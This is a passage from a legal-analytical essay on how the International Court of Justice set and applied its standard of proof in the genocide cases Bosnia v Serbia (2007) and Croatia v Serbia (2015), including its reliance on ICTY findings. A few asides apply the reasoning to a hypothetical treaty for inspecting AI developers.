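These figures support Higgins's complaint that the Court rarely states its standard. They are weaker evidence that failing to state it did any harm, since some of the 31 judgments may have depended on legal questions, with the facts undisputed. Bills also warns that a judgment contains only what the judges chose to publish, and that a phrase such as "beyond reasonable doubt" may not have the same meaning as in a national criminal court.

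She then read selected cases closely and compared the Court's language with what was at stake. Farnelli thinks the Court treated the three disputes about force much like ordinary claims. Bills instead groups them with the grave charges, under "conclusive" evidence, and puts genocide above them, under "fully conclusive" evidence. This disagreement between two specialists about the same judgments supports Higgins's position.

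Bills concludes that the Court adjusts its standard to the case within limits, and that the interests of the states before it explain most of the variation. In her view, the Court is cautious when a finding could badly damage a state's reputation or intrude on its sovereignty, and more pragmatic in less sensitive cases, such as many boundary disputes. If she is right, the Court demands more proof of grave charges partly because the accused is a state, and a private AI developer would not have the same claim to that caution.

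## Bosnia v Serbia (2007): fully conclusive evidence

In *Bosnia v Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice stated the standard of proof it was applying, which it had not done in *Oil Platforms* (2003). Rosalyn Higgins, who had criticised that omission at the time, was by then the Court's president. Bosnia had accused Serbia of genocide, and the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for that charge. Bosnia did not meet that standard, but it did prove that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

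### What each side asked for

Bosnia and Herzegovina broke away from Yugoslavia in 1992. Bosnian Serbs who opposed this had declared their own state, Republika Srpska, which never gained international recognition. Its army, under General Ratko Mladić, fought the Bosnian government until 1995 with support from what remained of Yugoslavia. Bosnia sued Yugoslavia in March 1993. By the time of the judgment, in February 2007, Serbia was the only respondent left.

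Bosnia's main claim was that Serbia had itself committed genocide, through its own forces and through the Bosnian Serb forces it backed. It also accused Serbia of conspiracy, incitement and complicity, and of failing to prevent and punish genocide.

Bosnia wanted the Court to decide on the balance of probabilities, because the case concerned a breach of treaty, not criminal guilt. Serbia argued, borrowing from *Corfu Channel*, that a charge "of such exceptional gravity" needed proof that would "leave no room for reasonable doubt". In that case, the Court had used the first phrase about the alleged connivance and the second about Albania's knowledge of the mines.

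In paragraph 209 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The judges had to be "fully convinced" that someone had committed genocide or one of the related acts in the Genocide Convention, such as complicity. The same standard applied to attribution, which is whether those acts count in law as the state's own. For the duties to prevent and punish genocide, the Court required "proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" (paragraph 210).

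The Court wrote that it had "long recognized" the rule in paragraph 209, but it cited only *Corfu Channel*. The judges in that case had referred to "conclusive evidence" and an unspecified "degree of certainty", so the word "fully" was new. The Court did not say whether "fully conclusive" meant the same as Serbia's "no room for reasonable doubt".

The two paragraphs seem to describe one standard that rises with the gravity of the charge, though their different wording for different obligations could mean there are two. "Appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" describes a scale, "fully conclusive" could be the top of it, and gravity is the only reason the Court gave in either paragraph. A single scale would also let the Court choose a level in between for a charge less serious than genocide but more serious than failing to prevent it. Neither reading establishes how far apart the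 two levels are, so a judge could take them to be 95% and 90%, or 95% and 70%. The Court did not accept Bosnia's argument for the balance of probabilities, even for its milder claims.

### Killings proved, intent unproved

The Court began with the killings. A UN commission of experts had collected statements that put the number killed in the attack on Kozarac, in the north-west, at 2,000 or even 5,000. The ICTY, which needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, found that at least 80 Muslim civilians had died when soldiers and police entered the villages there. For the Omarska camp, the commission had seven witness statements with figures from 1,000 to 3,000, while the ICTY was sure of at least 94 deaths. These figures don't all count the same thing, but they show how much lower a death toll can be when a court counts only the deaths it is sure of.

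Serbia disputed the numbers and the motives but never denied that Bosnian Serb forces and others had killed members of the group, so the Court did not have to choose between the figures. It found "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings in particular areas and camps throughout Bosnia. Most of the victims were Bosnian Muslims, which suggested that the killers might have targeted them systematically.

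The Court was not convinced that the killers had intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group, in whole or in part. Bosnia had no official document announcing a plan to destroy them, so it relied on a pattern of conduct. It argued that the camps were strikingly similar all over the country and that the victims everywhere belonged to the same group. The Court replied that such a pattern could prove a general plan only if "it could only point to the existence of such intent", a test it reworded in a later case.

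The judges saw another possible aim: to drive the Muslims out. In May 1992 the Bosnian Serb assembly had adopted six strategic goals, including a separate state, a corridor along the Drina river and an outlet to the sea. Two years later the Bosnian Serb president, Radovan Karadžić, described the first goal, in Bosnia's translation, as driving Croats and Muslims "from their homes" by force of war. Serbia disputed the translation. The Court thought even Bosnia's version, shocking as it was, did not necessarily mean destroying the Muslims, because the Bosnian Serbs could reach their goals by expelling them. It added that the ICTY had convicted nobody of genocide committed outside Srebrenica.

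Al-Khasawneh objected in his dissent that the Court had ignored what the Bosnian Serbs did and instead considered how they might best have achieved their goals (*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, 2007). He asked "what to make of the mass murder" if they had only wanted to move the Muslims and had done only what that required.

Murder can be a means of expulsion, since people flee when their neighbours are killed. A judge might think it 75% likely that the killers wanted to destroy the group and 25% likely that they wanted to terrify it into leaving. Bosnia would then win on the balance of probabilities but lose under a standard close to certainty. The strict standard probably affected the result most on this point. The Court never said how the case would have come out under the standard Bosnia had requested.

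### Srebrenica

The UN Security Council had declared Srebrenica, an enclave in eastern Bosnia, a safe area. Bosnian Serb forces attacked it on 6 July 1995. At first they meant only to shrink the enclave to the town itself, but they met little resistance and took all of it on 11 July. They then separated the men and older boys from their families, bused about 25,000 women, children and elderly people out of the territory, and killed more than 7,000 men.

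Expulsion was a much weaker explanation here, because the rest of the community was already leaving and the killers were shooting prisoners without trying to tell soldiers from civilians. The ICTY had also found signs of planning in the units' standard coded language, the scale of the executions and the consistent method of killing. It reasoned that killing so many of the men while removing everyone else would end the Muslim community at Srebrenica, which had numbered about 40,000, including refugees.

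The Court agreed that the massacre at Srebrenica was genocide, committed by members of the Bosnian Serb army. Bosnia had argued that the intent went back to earlier plans for the enclave, but the Court found it proven only from about 12 or 13 July. The late date helped Serbia because it left Belgrade very little time before the killings began to learn what Mladić's staff had decided.

### Serbia's control

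Serbia's support for the Bosnian Serbs was well documented. Mladić told their assembly in April 1995 that about 42% of his infantry ammunition came from stocks of the old Yugoslav army and 47% from the army of the new, smaller Yugoslavia. Belgrade also handled the pay and promotion of some of his officers. The Court found that Belgrade had given Republika Srpska considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing this support would have greatly limited what the Bosnian Serbs could do.

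That was not enough to make the massacre Serbia's own act. Following *Nicaragua*, the Court asked whether Serbia had given instructions for the operation in which the crimes took place, or had effective control over it. It found no proof of either. The evidence indicated that some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

Al-Khasawneh thought this was the wrong test. He preferred the ICTY's looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet even if the forces it backs choose their own means and tactics within a common strategy. He argued that the contras in *Nicaragua* could have pursued the aim they shared with the United States by attacking only military targets, so it made sense to ask who controlled their crimes. But if the shared aim is itself criminal, he argued, requiring control over each operation lets a state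 carry out its policy through others and escape responsibility. The majority replied that overall control stretched the link between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

This disagreement is about what Bosnia had to prove, rather than the standard of proof. Under the looser control test, Bosnia might have won even with the "fully conclusive" standard, since nobody seriously doubted that Serbia had armed and financed Mladić's army. Anyone who thinks the Court was too lenient with Serbia may therefore have more reason to blame the control test than the standard of proof.

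Bosnia also had to meet the standard on every part of its case. In an earlier article, *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023), Bills criticises the Court for applying the standard with little flexibility, even though direct evidence of intent is hard to find. She thinks this may have departed from earlier cases about grave charges. She also notes that the Court stressed the stigma of a finding of genocide but never explained the need for such a strict standard.

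The Court was similarly unwilling to treat a political statement as an admission. In June 2005 a Belgrade television channel showed a video of paramilitaries murdering six Muslim prisoners. The government of Serbia and Montenegro then condemned the Srebrenica killings and blamed "an undemocratic regime of terror and death". Bosnia called this an admission that the Yugoslav state was responsible. The Court regarded it as a political declaration that the government clearly hadn't meant as an admission, since Serbia was denying responsibility in court at the same time. Al-Khasawneh thought it was an admission. Admissions usually carry special weight with the Court, but here the government had blamed a fallen regime and had not said who gave the orders.

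### What Belgrade knew

Bosnia could still win on complicity if it showed that Belgrade had helped the killers while aware that genocide was about to happen or was under way. The Court found no conclusive proof that anyone had told Belgrade of the decision to kill the men when Mladić's staff made it. They made it only shortly before the killings, which took place mostly between 13 and 16 July.

Under paragraph 431 of the judgment, a state's duty to prevent genocide arises when it "learns of, or should normally have learned of, the existence of a serious risk" of genocide. The state must then use whatever means it has that are likely to deter the people it suspects, though it does not have to succeed. Bosnia therefore had to prove that Belgrade knew, or ought to have known, of a risk, but not that it knew of a crime.

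Suppose officials in Belgrade had written on 10 July that there was a 30% chance of genocide if Srebrenica fell. They would have thought genocide unlikely, but a court that found their note years later could be almost certain that they had known of the risk. A state may therefore have to act on a danger that will probably not materialise, even if the standard of proof is very strict. The Court did not say how big a risk has to be to count as serious.

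A treaty could set a similar condition for AI training, requiring it to stop when there is a serious risk that a system could cause a catastrophe. An inspector would have to prove the risk, but even a strict standard of proof would not require her to show that a catastrophe was likely. The Court also held in 2007 that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide then takes place. The treaty could not use that rule, because a halt has to come before the harm.

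The Court found that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once the Bosnian Serbs had decided to occupy Srebrenica. Carl Bildt, the European negotiator, had met Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, on 14 July and raised his concerns about the people there. The American general Wesley Clark testified at the ICTY that he had later asked Milošević how he could have allowed Mladić to kill them. According to Clark, Milošević answered, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying this. Serbia also had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs but did not show that it had used any of that influence to avert the killings.

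The majority was prepared to find only that Belgrade knew of the risk of genocide. Al-Khasawneh drew a stronger conclusion from much of the same evidence. He pointed out that Mladić had joined Bildt's meeting with Milošević, and that Karadžić had not known of such meetings. He accepted that each fact alone might not prove that Milošević knew of the coming genocide, but he thought that together the facts clearly showed that Belgrade was fully aware of, if not taking part in, the decisions about Srebrenica.

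Bosnia thus lost on complicity and won on prevention with largely the same evidence. The standard in paragraph 210 may really be lower, or the Court may have reached both results under a single standard, since knowledge of a risk is easier to prove than knowledge of a crime.

The duty to punish offers a slightly better clue. The genocide had not taken place on Serbia's territory, so Serbia did not have to try the killers itself, but it had to cooperate with the ICTY, which had charged Mladić. Bosnia cited press reports in which Serbia's own foreign minister said that the intelligence services knew where Mladić was living in Serbia. Serbia did not dispute the reports, and the Court considered it "sufficiently established" that Serbia had failed to cooperate fully. This wording is milder than "fully conclusive", though uncontested statements by a foreign minister might have met the stricter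 standard too.

### The votes

Fifteen judges sat in the case, including one appointed by each side, and they voted on the claims separately.

| Claim against Serbia | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | Not responsible | 13–2 |
| Conspiracy and incitement | Not responsible | 13–2 |
| Complicity in genocide | Not responsible | 11–4 |
| Failing to prevent genocide at Srebrenica | Breach | 12–3 |
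| Failing to hand over Mladić and cooperate fully with the ICTY | Breach | 14–1 |
| Failing to obey the Court's provisional measures of 1993 | Breach | 13–2 |

Al-Khasawneh and Ahmed Mahiou, the judge appointed by Bosnia, would have held Serbia responsible for committing genocide. Three others, including Peter Tomka, thought Serbia had not breached its duty to prevent genocide. The remaining ten judges agreed with the Court on both points. Amerasinghe (2008), in *The Bosnia Genocide Case*, notes that a large majority shared the Court's view of the evidence. The vote on complicity was the closest of the six.

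The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation. It could have done so for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide only if it was sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty, and it said it clearly could not conclude that. A state can therefore breach this duty even if no one can prove that its inaction made a difference, but in that case it will probably not have to pay for the deaths.

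### The blacked-out minutes

Bosnia suspected that the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, one of Yugoslavia's highest decision-making bodies during the war, contained better evidence of Belgrade's role. Serbia had given the minutes to the ICTY, which was trying Milošević. According to *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007), an article from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR), the ICTY agreed to keep most of them sealed because Serbia invoked national security. A Serbian official had earlier told IWPR that a major concern was how the minutes might affect Bosnia's genocide case.

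Bosnia's copies were partly blacked out. Bosnia twice asked the Court for the full text, and argued that Serbia's refusal to produce it should reverse the burden of proof on attribution. It also suggested that the Court could draw its own conclusions from the refusal.

The Court refused both requests. It said that Bosnia already had extensive documentation, especially from the ICTY's records, and had made ample use of it. It also said it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion about drawing conclusions, but it did not draw any.

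Al-Khasawneh called this reasoning "worse than its failure to act". He thought the minutes would probably have shed light on intent and attribution, the two points that Bosnia had most trouble proving. He pointed out that under the Court's Statute, the judges take formal note of a party's refusal, not of the other party's suggestion. He would have expected them either to shift the burden to Serbia or to let Bosnia rely more freely on inference, as *Corfu Channel* had allowed Britain to do. He accepted that the gravity of genocide called for strict proof, but thought Bosnia could have met that standard if the Court had handled the evidence differently.

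His criticism of the Court's reason is convincing, because the amount of evidence Bosnia had did not show that it had the evidence it needed. A gap in the evidence is more serious under a strict standard, since a party that has to make the judges almost certain can rarely do without the best documents.

The Court's refusal to draw an inference has some merit. *Corfu Channel* supports Al-Khasawneh less clearly than he suggests, because the Court also drew no conclusion in that case when Britain withheld its naval orders. Even the inferences it allowed against Albania had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Serbia could have blacked out the minutes for several reasons, such as protecting military secrets or hiding how much it had paid the Bosnian Serbs. A judge might reasonably have become more suspicious of Serbia without being fully convinced that it had directed the massacre.

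The minutes may also have contained less than Bosnia hoped. Mladić's staff seem to have decided on the killings within a few days, and a council in Belgrade would more likely have discussed money, weapons and officers. The material already public fits this. A former Yugoslav president testified that the council had decided in 1993 to formalise its support for Bosnian Serb officers through a special personnel office, and other passages suggested that Belgrade was still paying such officers in 1998. More evidence of this kind would not have satisfied the effective-control test.

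These points do not explain why the Court never asked to see the full minutes. Serbia would have had to either produce them, letting the judges see whether they mattered, or refuse, which the judges could have noted. Some observers blamed Bosnia's lawyers for not pressing hard enough, but Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, told IWPR that they had asked for an order and the Court had said it had enough evidence.

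The judges trying Milošević did have access to the sealed minutes. In June 2004, halfway through his trial, they ruled that the evidence was strong enough for a court to find beyond reasonable doubt that he had taken part in a plan to destroy part of Bosnia's Muslims. That ruling decided only whether the trial should continue, and the ICJ gave no weight to rulings of that kind. Milošević died in March 2006, before the judges reached a verdict.

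## Findings of the Yugoslavia tribunal as evidence

In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice sent two naval officers to Saranda to find out what a look-out could see at night. It could not investigate the war in Bosnia that way, because the war had lasted more than three years and Bosnia's allegations covered camps and villages all over the country. The Court therefore took many of its facts from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which was trying individuals for the same killings. The tribunal's findings allowed Bosnia to meet a very strict standard of proof, at least for Srebrenica. But the case against Serbia then depended partly on whom the tribunal had tried and on what charges.

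### Why the Court relied on the tribunal

Unlike the ICJ, the ICTY could require UN member states to help it take testimony and produce evidence. Its investigators first reached the execution sites around Srebrenica in January 1996, and the forensic evidence they gathered there supported much of what survivors had said. Its trials usually lasted months or years. The accused could question the witnesses against them, and the prosecution had to disclose any material that might help clear the accused.

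Bosnia relied heavily on the tribunal's records. Serbia at first attacked the tribunal's procedures and neutrality, but by the 2006 hearings it too was relying on the tribunal's judgments. The change suited Serbia, because the tribunal had found genocide in only one of the places Bosnia cited, Srebrenica.

In *Armed Activities* (2005), the International Court of Justice gave special attention to testimony from people directly involved in events, if experienced judges had cross-examined them. In 2007 the Court decided that the ICTY's fact-finding fitted this description, though it insisted that it had to determine the facts for itself.

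The Court also rejected Serbia's argument that a state could be responsible for genocide only after a criminal court had convicted someone of it. The judges pointed out that leaders who commit genocide may still control the police and the courts, and that there may be no international tribunal to try them.

### The scale of weight

In paragraphs 212 to 224 of its judgment, the Court decided how much evidential weight to give each stage of an ICTY case.

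| ICTY material | What it rests on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide charge in an indictment | The prosecutor's allegation | None |
| Decision to omit or drop a genocide charge | The prosecutor's choice | "May … be significant" |
| Judge's confirmation of an indictment | A prima facie case | None |
| International arrest warrant from three judges | Reasonable grounds for belief | None |
| Refusal to acquit at the close of the prosecution case | Evidence that could support a conviction | None |
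| Findings of fact in a trial judgment | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | "Highly persuasive" |
| Evaluation of those facts, for instance of intent | The trial judges' assessment | "Due weight" |
| Sentencing judgment after a guilty plea | Agreed facts, with a check by the judges | "A certain weight" |

The Court did not assign a separate weight to appeal judgments. Trial findings lost their weight if an appeal overturned them. The ICTY's five appeal judges did not rehear the witnesses, but they could consider new evidence that might have changed the verdict.

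The Court used the case of Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb leader, to explain why it gave no weight to rulings made at the close of the prosecution case. In August 2005 the ICTY refused to dismiss the genocide charge against him, because a court could have convicted him on the prosecution's evidence. A year later, after also hearing the defence, it acquitted him of genocide. It found that the acts had taken place but did not find that he had the necessary intent.

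This example weakens one criticism of the judgment. Opinio Juris' blog post *Did the ICJ Turn a Blind Eye to Evidence of Serbia’s Guilt?* (2007) criticized "an odd disconnect" between the Court's result and the tribunal's findings about Serbia's leaders. It cited a ruling about a plan to destroy part of a group, apparently the mid-trial ruling in Slobodan Milošević's case. That ruling came at the same stage as the one on Krajišnik in 2005, so it did not establish that the plan existed. The Court was not entirely consistent, though, because it quoted the Milošević ruling when describing the killings at Luka camp, where a witness had seen about 100 bodies. This probably made no difference, since Serbia did not deny that such killings took place.

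Indictments failed as evidence for a similar reason. Bosnia claimed that Serb forces had tried to prevent births among Muslims, and cited an indictment according to which a rape victim could no longer have children. The Court did not find this persuasive, because the accused had died before trial and no judge had tested the allegation.

A guilty plea is reliable evidence mainly of what the accused admits. A former guard at the Sušica camp said he had seen 3,000 Muslims killed. The camp's commander, Dragan Nikolić, pleaded guilty to murdering nine detainees. His plea is good evidence of those nine murders but does little to confirm or refute the guard's figure.

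### Krstić and Blagojević

The ICJ relied most on two trials about Srebrenica. Radislav Krstić commanded the Drina Corps of the Bosnian Serb army, and Vidoje Blagojević commanded one of its brigades. The ICTY convicted Krstić of genocide in 2001, and its appeal judges reduced the conviction to aiding and abetting genocide in 2004. The tribunal convicted Blagojević of complicity in genocide in 2005, and his appeal was still pending when the ICJ gave judgment.

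Both trial courts had found that Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men. The ICJ said it was "fully persuaded" that the killings had taken place and did not repeat the investigation. Serbia questioned the number of dead but not the general account.

On intent, the ICJ mostly followed the Krstić judgments. The trial judges had inferred a plan from how the army organised the executions. The appeal judges accepted this and noted that the dead men made up about a fifth of the Muslim community at Srebrenica. They also held that this community was a substantial enough part of the Bosnian Muslims that trying to destroy it counted as genocide. The ICJ saw no reason to disagree with these findings.

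Bosnia wanted the Court to find that the genocidal intent had existed earlier. In March 1995 Radovan Karadžić had ordered his army to create "an unbearable situation of total insecurity with no hope of further survival" in the enclaves of Srebrenica and Žepa. Bosnia's counsel argued that no statement of an intent to destroy could be clearer. The Court answered that driving the inhabitants out would have achieved the order's purpose. It cited the Krstić appeal judges, who had found this order and a related one "insufficiently clear" to prove genocidal intent.

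The Blagojević judgment helped Bosnia more than the Krstić trial judgment did. It described the crimes as "one single scheme to commit genocide" and linked them to an operation ordered on 2 July, whereas the Krstić trial judges had been sure only that the killings from 13 July onwards belonged to a plan. The ICJ reconciled the two by reading the Blagojević judgment as a whole. The Blagojević judges had also found that the army at first meant only to shrink the enclave, and they had based their conclusion about intent on what happened after the town fell. The ICJ therefore dated the intent to about 12 or 13 July.

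This was a reasonable way to read the two judgments, but neither trial had been about what Belgrade knew, and the ICTY had not decided whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre. The ICJ had to decide that itself, and Bosnia's main claim failed on that question.

The ICJ took a risk by relying on the Blagojević judgment while it was still under appeal. *A Case Study in Underachievement* (Hoare, 2011) reports that the tribunal's appeal judges had acquitted Blagojević of all genocide-related charges by June 2010, when the tribunal convicted two more officers of genocide, Vujadin Popović and Ljubiša Beara, who then appealed. Blagojević's acquittal did not undermine the ICJ's finding, because it concerned what he personally had known, and the Krstić judgments still established that genocide had taken place. If the appeal judges had instead rejected that conclusion, the ICJ's final judgment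 would have rested partly on overturned findings.

### Criminal findings in a case against a state

The tribunal's trial findings were probably the best evidence Bosnia could have had. Judges had spent months on the evidence, heard defence lawyers cross-examine the witnesses, and given reasons for finding the facts proved to the criminal standard. By contrast, Britain had lost part of its case in 1949 because its main witness was repeating what others had told him.

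Convictions are more useful as evidence than acquittals. Any fact the ICTY found beyond reasonable doubt also meets a lower standard of proof, but an acquittal means only that the tribunal was not sure enough of that person's guilt. Goran Jelisić pleaded guilty to 13 murders, and the ICTY acquitted him of genocide. His acquittal is weak evidence about the intentions of the people who ran the war. Yet the ICJ counted the absence of genocide convictions outside Srebrenica against Bosnia's claim of a general plan.

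Gaja (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja*, argued that the Court had given too little weight to the differences between judging a state and judging a person. He was writing in the later case between Croatia and Serbia, but his criticism also covered the 2007 judgment. He pointed out that a state and its agents can have different intentions. For example, a UN commission on Darfur had found that Sudan's government did not intend to destroy a group, though individual soldiers or militiamen might have. Conversely, the conduct of many officers together may reveal a plan to destroy a group even if no single officer's conduct does. A series of criminal trials could then end in acquittals even though the state had such a plan.

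Gaja also noted that criminal courts have reasons to define genocide narrowly. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for instance, requires judges to resolve any ambiguity in a crime's definition in favour of the accused. That rule protects people from punishment, and there is no obvious reason to extend it to states.

He objected mainly to the standard of proof the Court had applied in 2007, which he thought was proof beyond reasonable doubt under another name. On complicity, the Court had even written that a necessary fact was "not established beyond any doubt". He quoted a speech that Rosalyn Higgins gave as the Court's president later that year, in which she called the 2007 standard "simply a comparable standard" to the criminal one, worded to suit a civil case better. Her speech has no legal force, but it explains what "fully conclusive" means more clearly than the judgment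 does.

Gaja found it difficult to explain why a serious charge should make a state's responsibility harder to establish. He cited the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. In 2003 it refused to adopt the criminal standard because it was not trying individuals, and it denied that the seriousness of a matter fundamentally changed how much evidence the commission needed. Gaja conceded that the difference between the two approaches might not be very large, but he thought his own might make it easier for a state to bring a claim of genocide.

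If Higgins was right that the standards were comparable, the ICTY's acquittals were somewhat better evidence for Serbia, because evidence that failed to prove genocidal intent at the tribunal would probably have failed at the Court too. This holds only when both courts have the same evidence and are judging the same people's intent, so it does not make Jelisić's acquittal a finding about his leaders' intent.

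### Charges that prosecutors left out

The Court gives no weight to a charge of genocide, but it may give weight to the absence of one. In 2007 it treated prosecutors' decisions to drop or omit genocide charges, together with the acquittals, as a reason to doubt there had been a general plan. In *Croatia v Serbia* (2015), it had to rely more heavily on the absence of charges, because the ICTY's prosecutor had never charged anyone with genocide against the Croats in Croatia. The Court considered this significant, particularly since the prosecutor had charged very senior leaders with other crimes there.

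There is some logic to treating a prosecutor's choice of charges as evidence. The Court trusts ministers most when they say something that hurts their own side. Similarly, a prosecutor might be expected to charge the gravest crime the evidence supports, so her decision not to charge a graver one suggests that the evidence for it was weak.

But prosecutors may have other reasons for not charging genocide. As Gaja explained, the ICTY could also convict people of crimes against humanity and war crimes, which partly overlap with genocide and are generally easier to prove. The prosecutor therefore sometimes left genocide out. Bosnia and Croatia had no such alternative, because the Genocide Convention gave the ICJ jurisdiction over genocide but not over those other crimes.

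The International Court of Justice's survey of the tribunal's cases shows that a missing genocide charge is weak evidence that no genocide occurred. Prosecutors withdrew genocide charges against two officers, Dragan Obrenović and Momir Nikolić, who pleaded guilty to crimes against humanity at Srebrenica, where both the tribunal and the Court found that genocide had taken place. Others charged over Srebrenica never faced a genocide charge. Prosecutors also never charged anyone with genocide for any part of the war in Croatia. Plea bargains can't explain that, so it deserves more weight. But prosecutors might have had a general preference for charging crimes that are easier to prove.

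The ICTY had made detailed findings about Bosnian Serb officers, but its record was thinnest on Serbia, the state that Bosnia was suing. Milošević was the only leader of Serbia whom the tribunal had charged with genocide, and he died before the verdict, so the Court had no final findings about him. The tribunal had charged three other Belgrade officials over Srebrenica, but not with genocide, and their cases were unfinished.

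Karadžić and Ratko Mladić had not yet stood trial either. Waiting for their trials would probably not have helped Bosnia prove a wider genocide, because the ICTY convicted both men of genocide at Srebrenica but acquitted them of genocide elsewhere in Bosnia.

### When there has been no trial

Hamilton and Goldstone (2008) had serious concerns about how the Court relied on the tribunal in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. They doubted that the Court would ever hold a state responsible for genocide beyond what criminal courts had already established against individuals. Goldstone knew the tribunal from the inside, having served as its chief prosecutor.

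In 2007 the Court also showed that it could trust careful work by other bodies. It gave considerable authority to the UN Secretary-General's 1999 report on Srebrenica because the report was prepared independently and with care, and drew on many sources, including interviews with participants and classified UN files.

Bosnia proved genocide only at Srebrenica, which was also the only place where the ICTY had convicted anyone of it. The convictions do not fully explain this, since the evidence of intent was also strongest there. But a very high standard is much easier to meet when a body with the power to obtain documents and question witnesses has already tested the facts. If a treaty required fully conclusive evidence that an AI system was dangerous, it would need a body able to examine the system and the developer's records beforehand, because otherwise the developers who had kept inspectors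 out would be the hardest to stop.

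## Croatia v Serbia (2015) and the request for a looser test of intent

Croatia sued Yugoslavia for genocide in July 1999. As in Bosnia's case, Serbia was the respondent by the time of the judgment. Serbia counter-claimed that Croatia had committed genocide against Serbs. In *Croatia v Serbia* (2015), the ICJ rejected both claims. It found that each side's forces had killed and seriously harmed members of the other group, which can constitute genocide under the Genocide Convention, but it did not find genocidal intent on either side. Croatia had asked the judges to relax their test for inferring that intent. They reworded the test but said its meaning had not changed.

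### Claim and counter-claim

Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991. The Yugoslav army and local Serb forces attacked towns and villages where Croats lived, and Serb leaders set up their own state inside Croatia, the Republic of Serb Krajina. Croatia claimed that these forces had tried to destroy the Croats in the regions they attacked. It said 12,500 people had died, a figure that Serbia disputed and the Court did not check.

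Serbia's counter-claim concerned Operation Storm, the offensive in which Croatia retook the Krajina in August 1995. Serbia estimated that between 180,000 and 220,000 Serbs fled.

Much of the violence in Croatia's claim took place in 1991, but the new Yugoslav state that later became Serbia was bound by the Convention only from 27 April 1992. Croatia argued that this state had inherited the old Yugoslavia's responsibility. The Court held, by eleven votes to six, that it could hear the claim about the earlier events. It did not have to decide whether a state can inherit responsibility for genocide, because the claim failed for lack of intent.

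### The agreed standard and the disputed burden

The Court dealt with the standard of proof in three short paragraphs. Both states accepted the standard from 2007, so the judges did not defend it. They repeated that the evidence had to be "fully conclusive" and applied this to both the claim and the counter-claim. Neither state had much to gain from challenging the standard, because a lower one would have helped it as accuser but hurt it as accused.

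One judge went further, in an opinion published with the judgment, and called it a "well-settled principle of law" that a graver offence needs a higher standard of proof (ICJ, 2015). That is too confident, because in 2007 the Court had cited only *Corfu Channel* for the principle, and Judge Gaja disputed it in *Croatia v Serbia* itself.

The parties disagreed about the burden of proof. Croatia argued that Serbia was in the best position to explain events in territory under its exclusive control, and that the Court should count a failure to explain them against Serbia. The judges agreed that a respondent has to cooperate by producing evidence it holds, and noted that Serbia had given Croatia about 200 documents in 2010 and 2011. But they would not make Serbia prove that no genocidal acts had occurred, and said they could not demand explanations from it. This seems harder on the accuser than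 *Corfu Channel*, where the Court had held that a state asked about events in its territory could not simply reply that it knew nothing.

Croatia also had trouble with its witness statements. Some were unsigned records of police interviews, apparently in the officers' words. The Court gave no weight to any statement that the witness had neither signed nor later confirmed. It accepted second-hand accounts only if other witnesses or credible evidence supported them.

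### Acts proved on both sides

The Court found that the Yugoslav army and Serb forces had killed many Croats, and had tortured, raped and otherwise abused others so badly that the harm could contribute to the group's destruction. It rejected Croatia's claims that these forces had also created conditions of life meant to destroy the group and prevented births within it. It found, for instance, that people had gone without food and medical care, but not systematically or generally.

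On the counter-claim, the Court was "fully convinced" that Croatian soldiers and police had killed and ill-treated Serbs. The Court's best evidence came from the ICTY's trial of three Croatian generals. The trial judges had identified individual killings in at least seven places, including 23 in Knin in August 1995. They acquitted one general and convicted the other two, Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač. The appeal judges acquitted both men but did not overturn the findings about the killings.

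The ICTY had not examined attacks on columns of fleeing Serbs, so the ICJ assessed the evidence itself. It called Serbia's evidence "not entirely conclusive" and saw substantial doubt about the scale and origin of the attacks. But it found enough evidence that Croatian forces had carried out some of them, or had let them happen, and that people had died. This finding can be reconciled with a "fully conclusive" standard, because a judge can be sure that soldiers killed some refugees without being sure how many, or who fired on each column.

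Serbia failed to prove that Croatia had shelled towns in the Krajina indiscriminately. The ICTY's trial judges had treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. The appeal judges found no legal basis for that distance and acquitted Gotovina and Markač by three votes to two. Serbia pointed out that the three trial judges had been unanimous, so five of the eight judges who had considered the shelling thought it indiscriminate. The ICJ followed the appeal judges because their decision was the tribunal's final one. This mattered because "killing" in the Convention means intentional killing, so it excludes civilians killed by accident in an attack on a military target.

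### From "could only point to" to "could reasonably be drawn"

The Court observed that the two states disagreed less about what had happened than about what it showed about the perpetrators' intent. Neither expected to find a written plan for genocide, and both accepted that judges could infer intent from a pattern of conduct. They disagreed about how clearly the pattern had to show it.

In 2007 the Court had said that a pattern of conduct must be one that "could only point to" genocidal intent. Croatia called this excessively restrictive and said it had found no earlier authority for the test and no international court that had applied it since. It proposed wording from the ICTY's 2012 trial judgment against Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general. The judges in that case would infer genocidal intent from all the evidence taken together if this was the only reasonable inference. Serbia replied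 that the two tests were equally strict.

The Court began its answer, in paragraph 148, by recalling that in 2007 it had accepted inference as a way of proving intent. It reasoned that inference would be impossible if every other explanation had to be ruled out, however far-fetched, so the 2007 test must have referred only to reasonable explanations. It concluded that genocidal intent has to be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn", and that the Tolimir test was in substance the same. The Court thus adopted much of the wording Croatia wanted, but held that this did not change the test.

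The word "reasonably" matters because some other explanation is nearly always conceivable. Suppose a landlord has dated photographs showing an undamaged worktop on the day his tenant moved in, and the tenant says an intruder must have burned it and left without taking anything. Because her story is possible, the landlord might lose under a literal "could only point to" test. Under the 2015 wording, an arbiter can ignore her story unless she has some evidence of a break-in.

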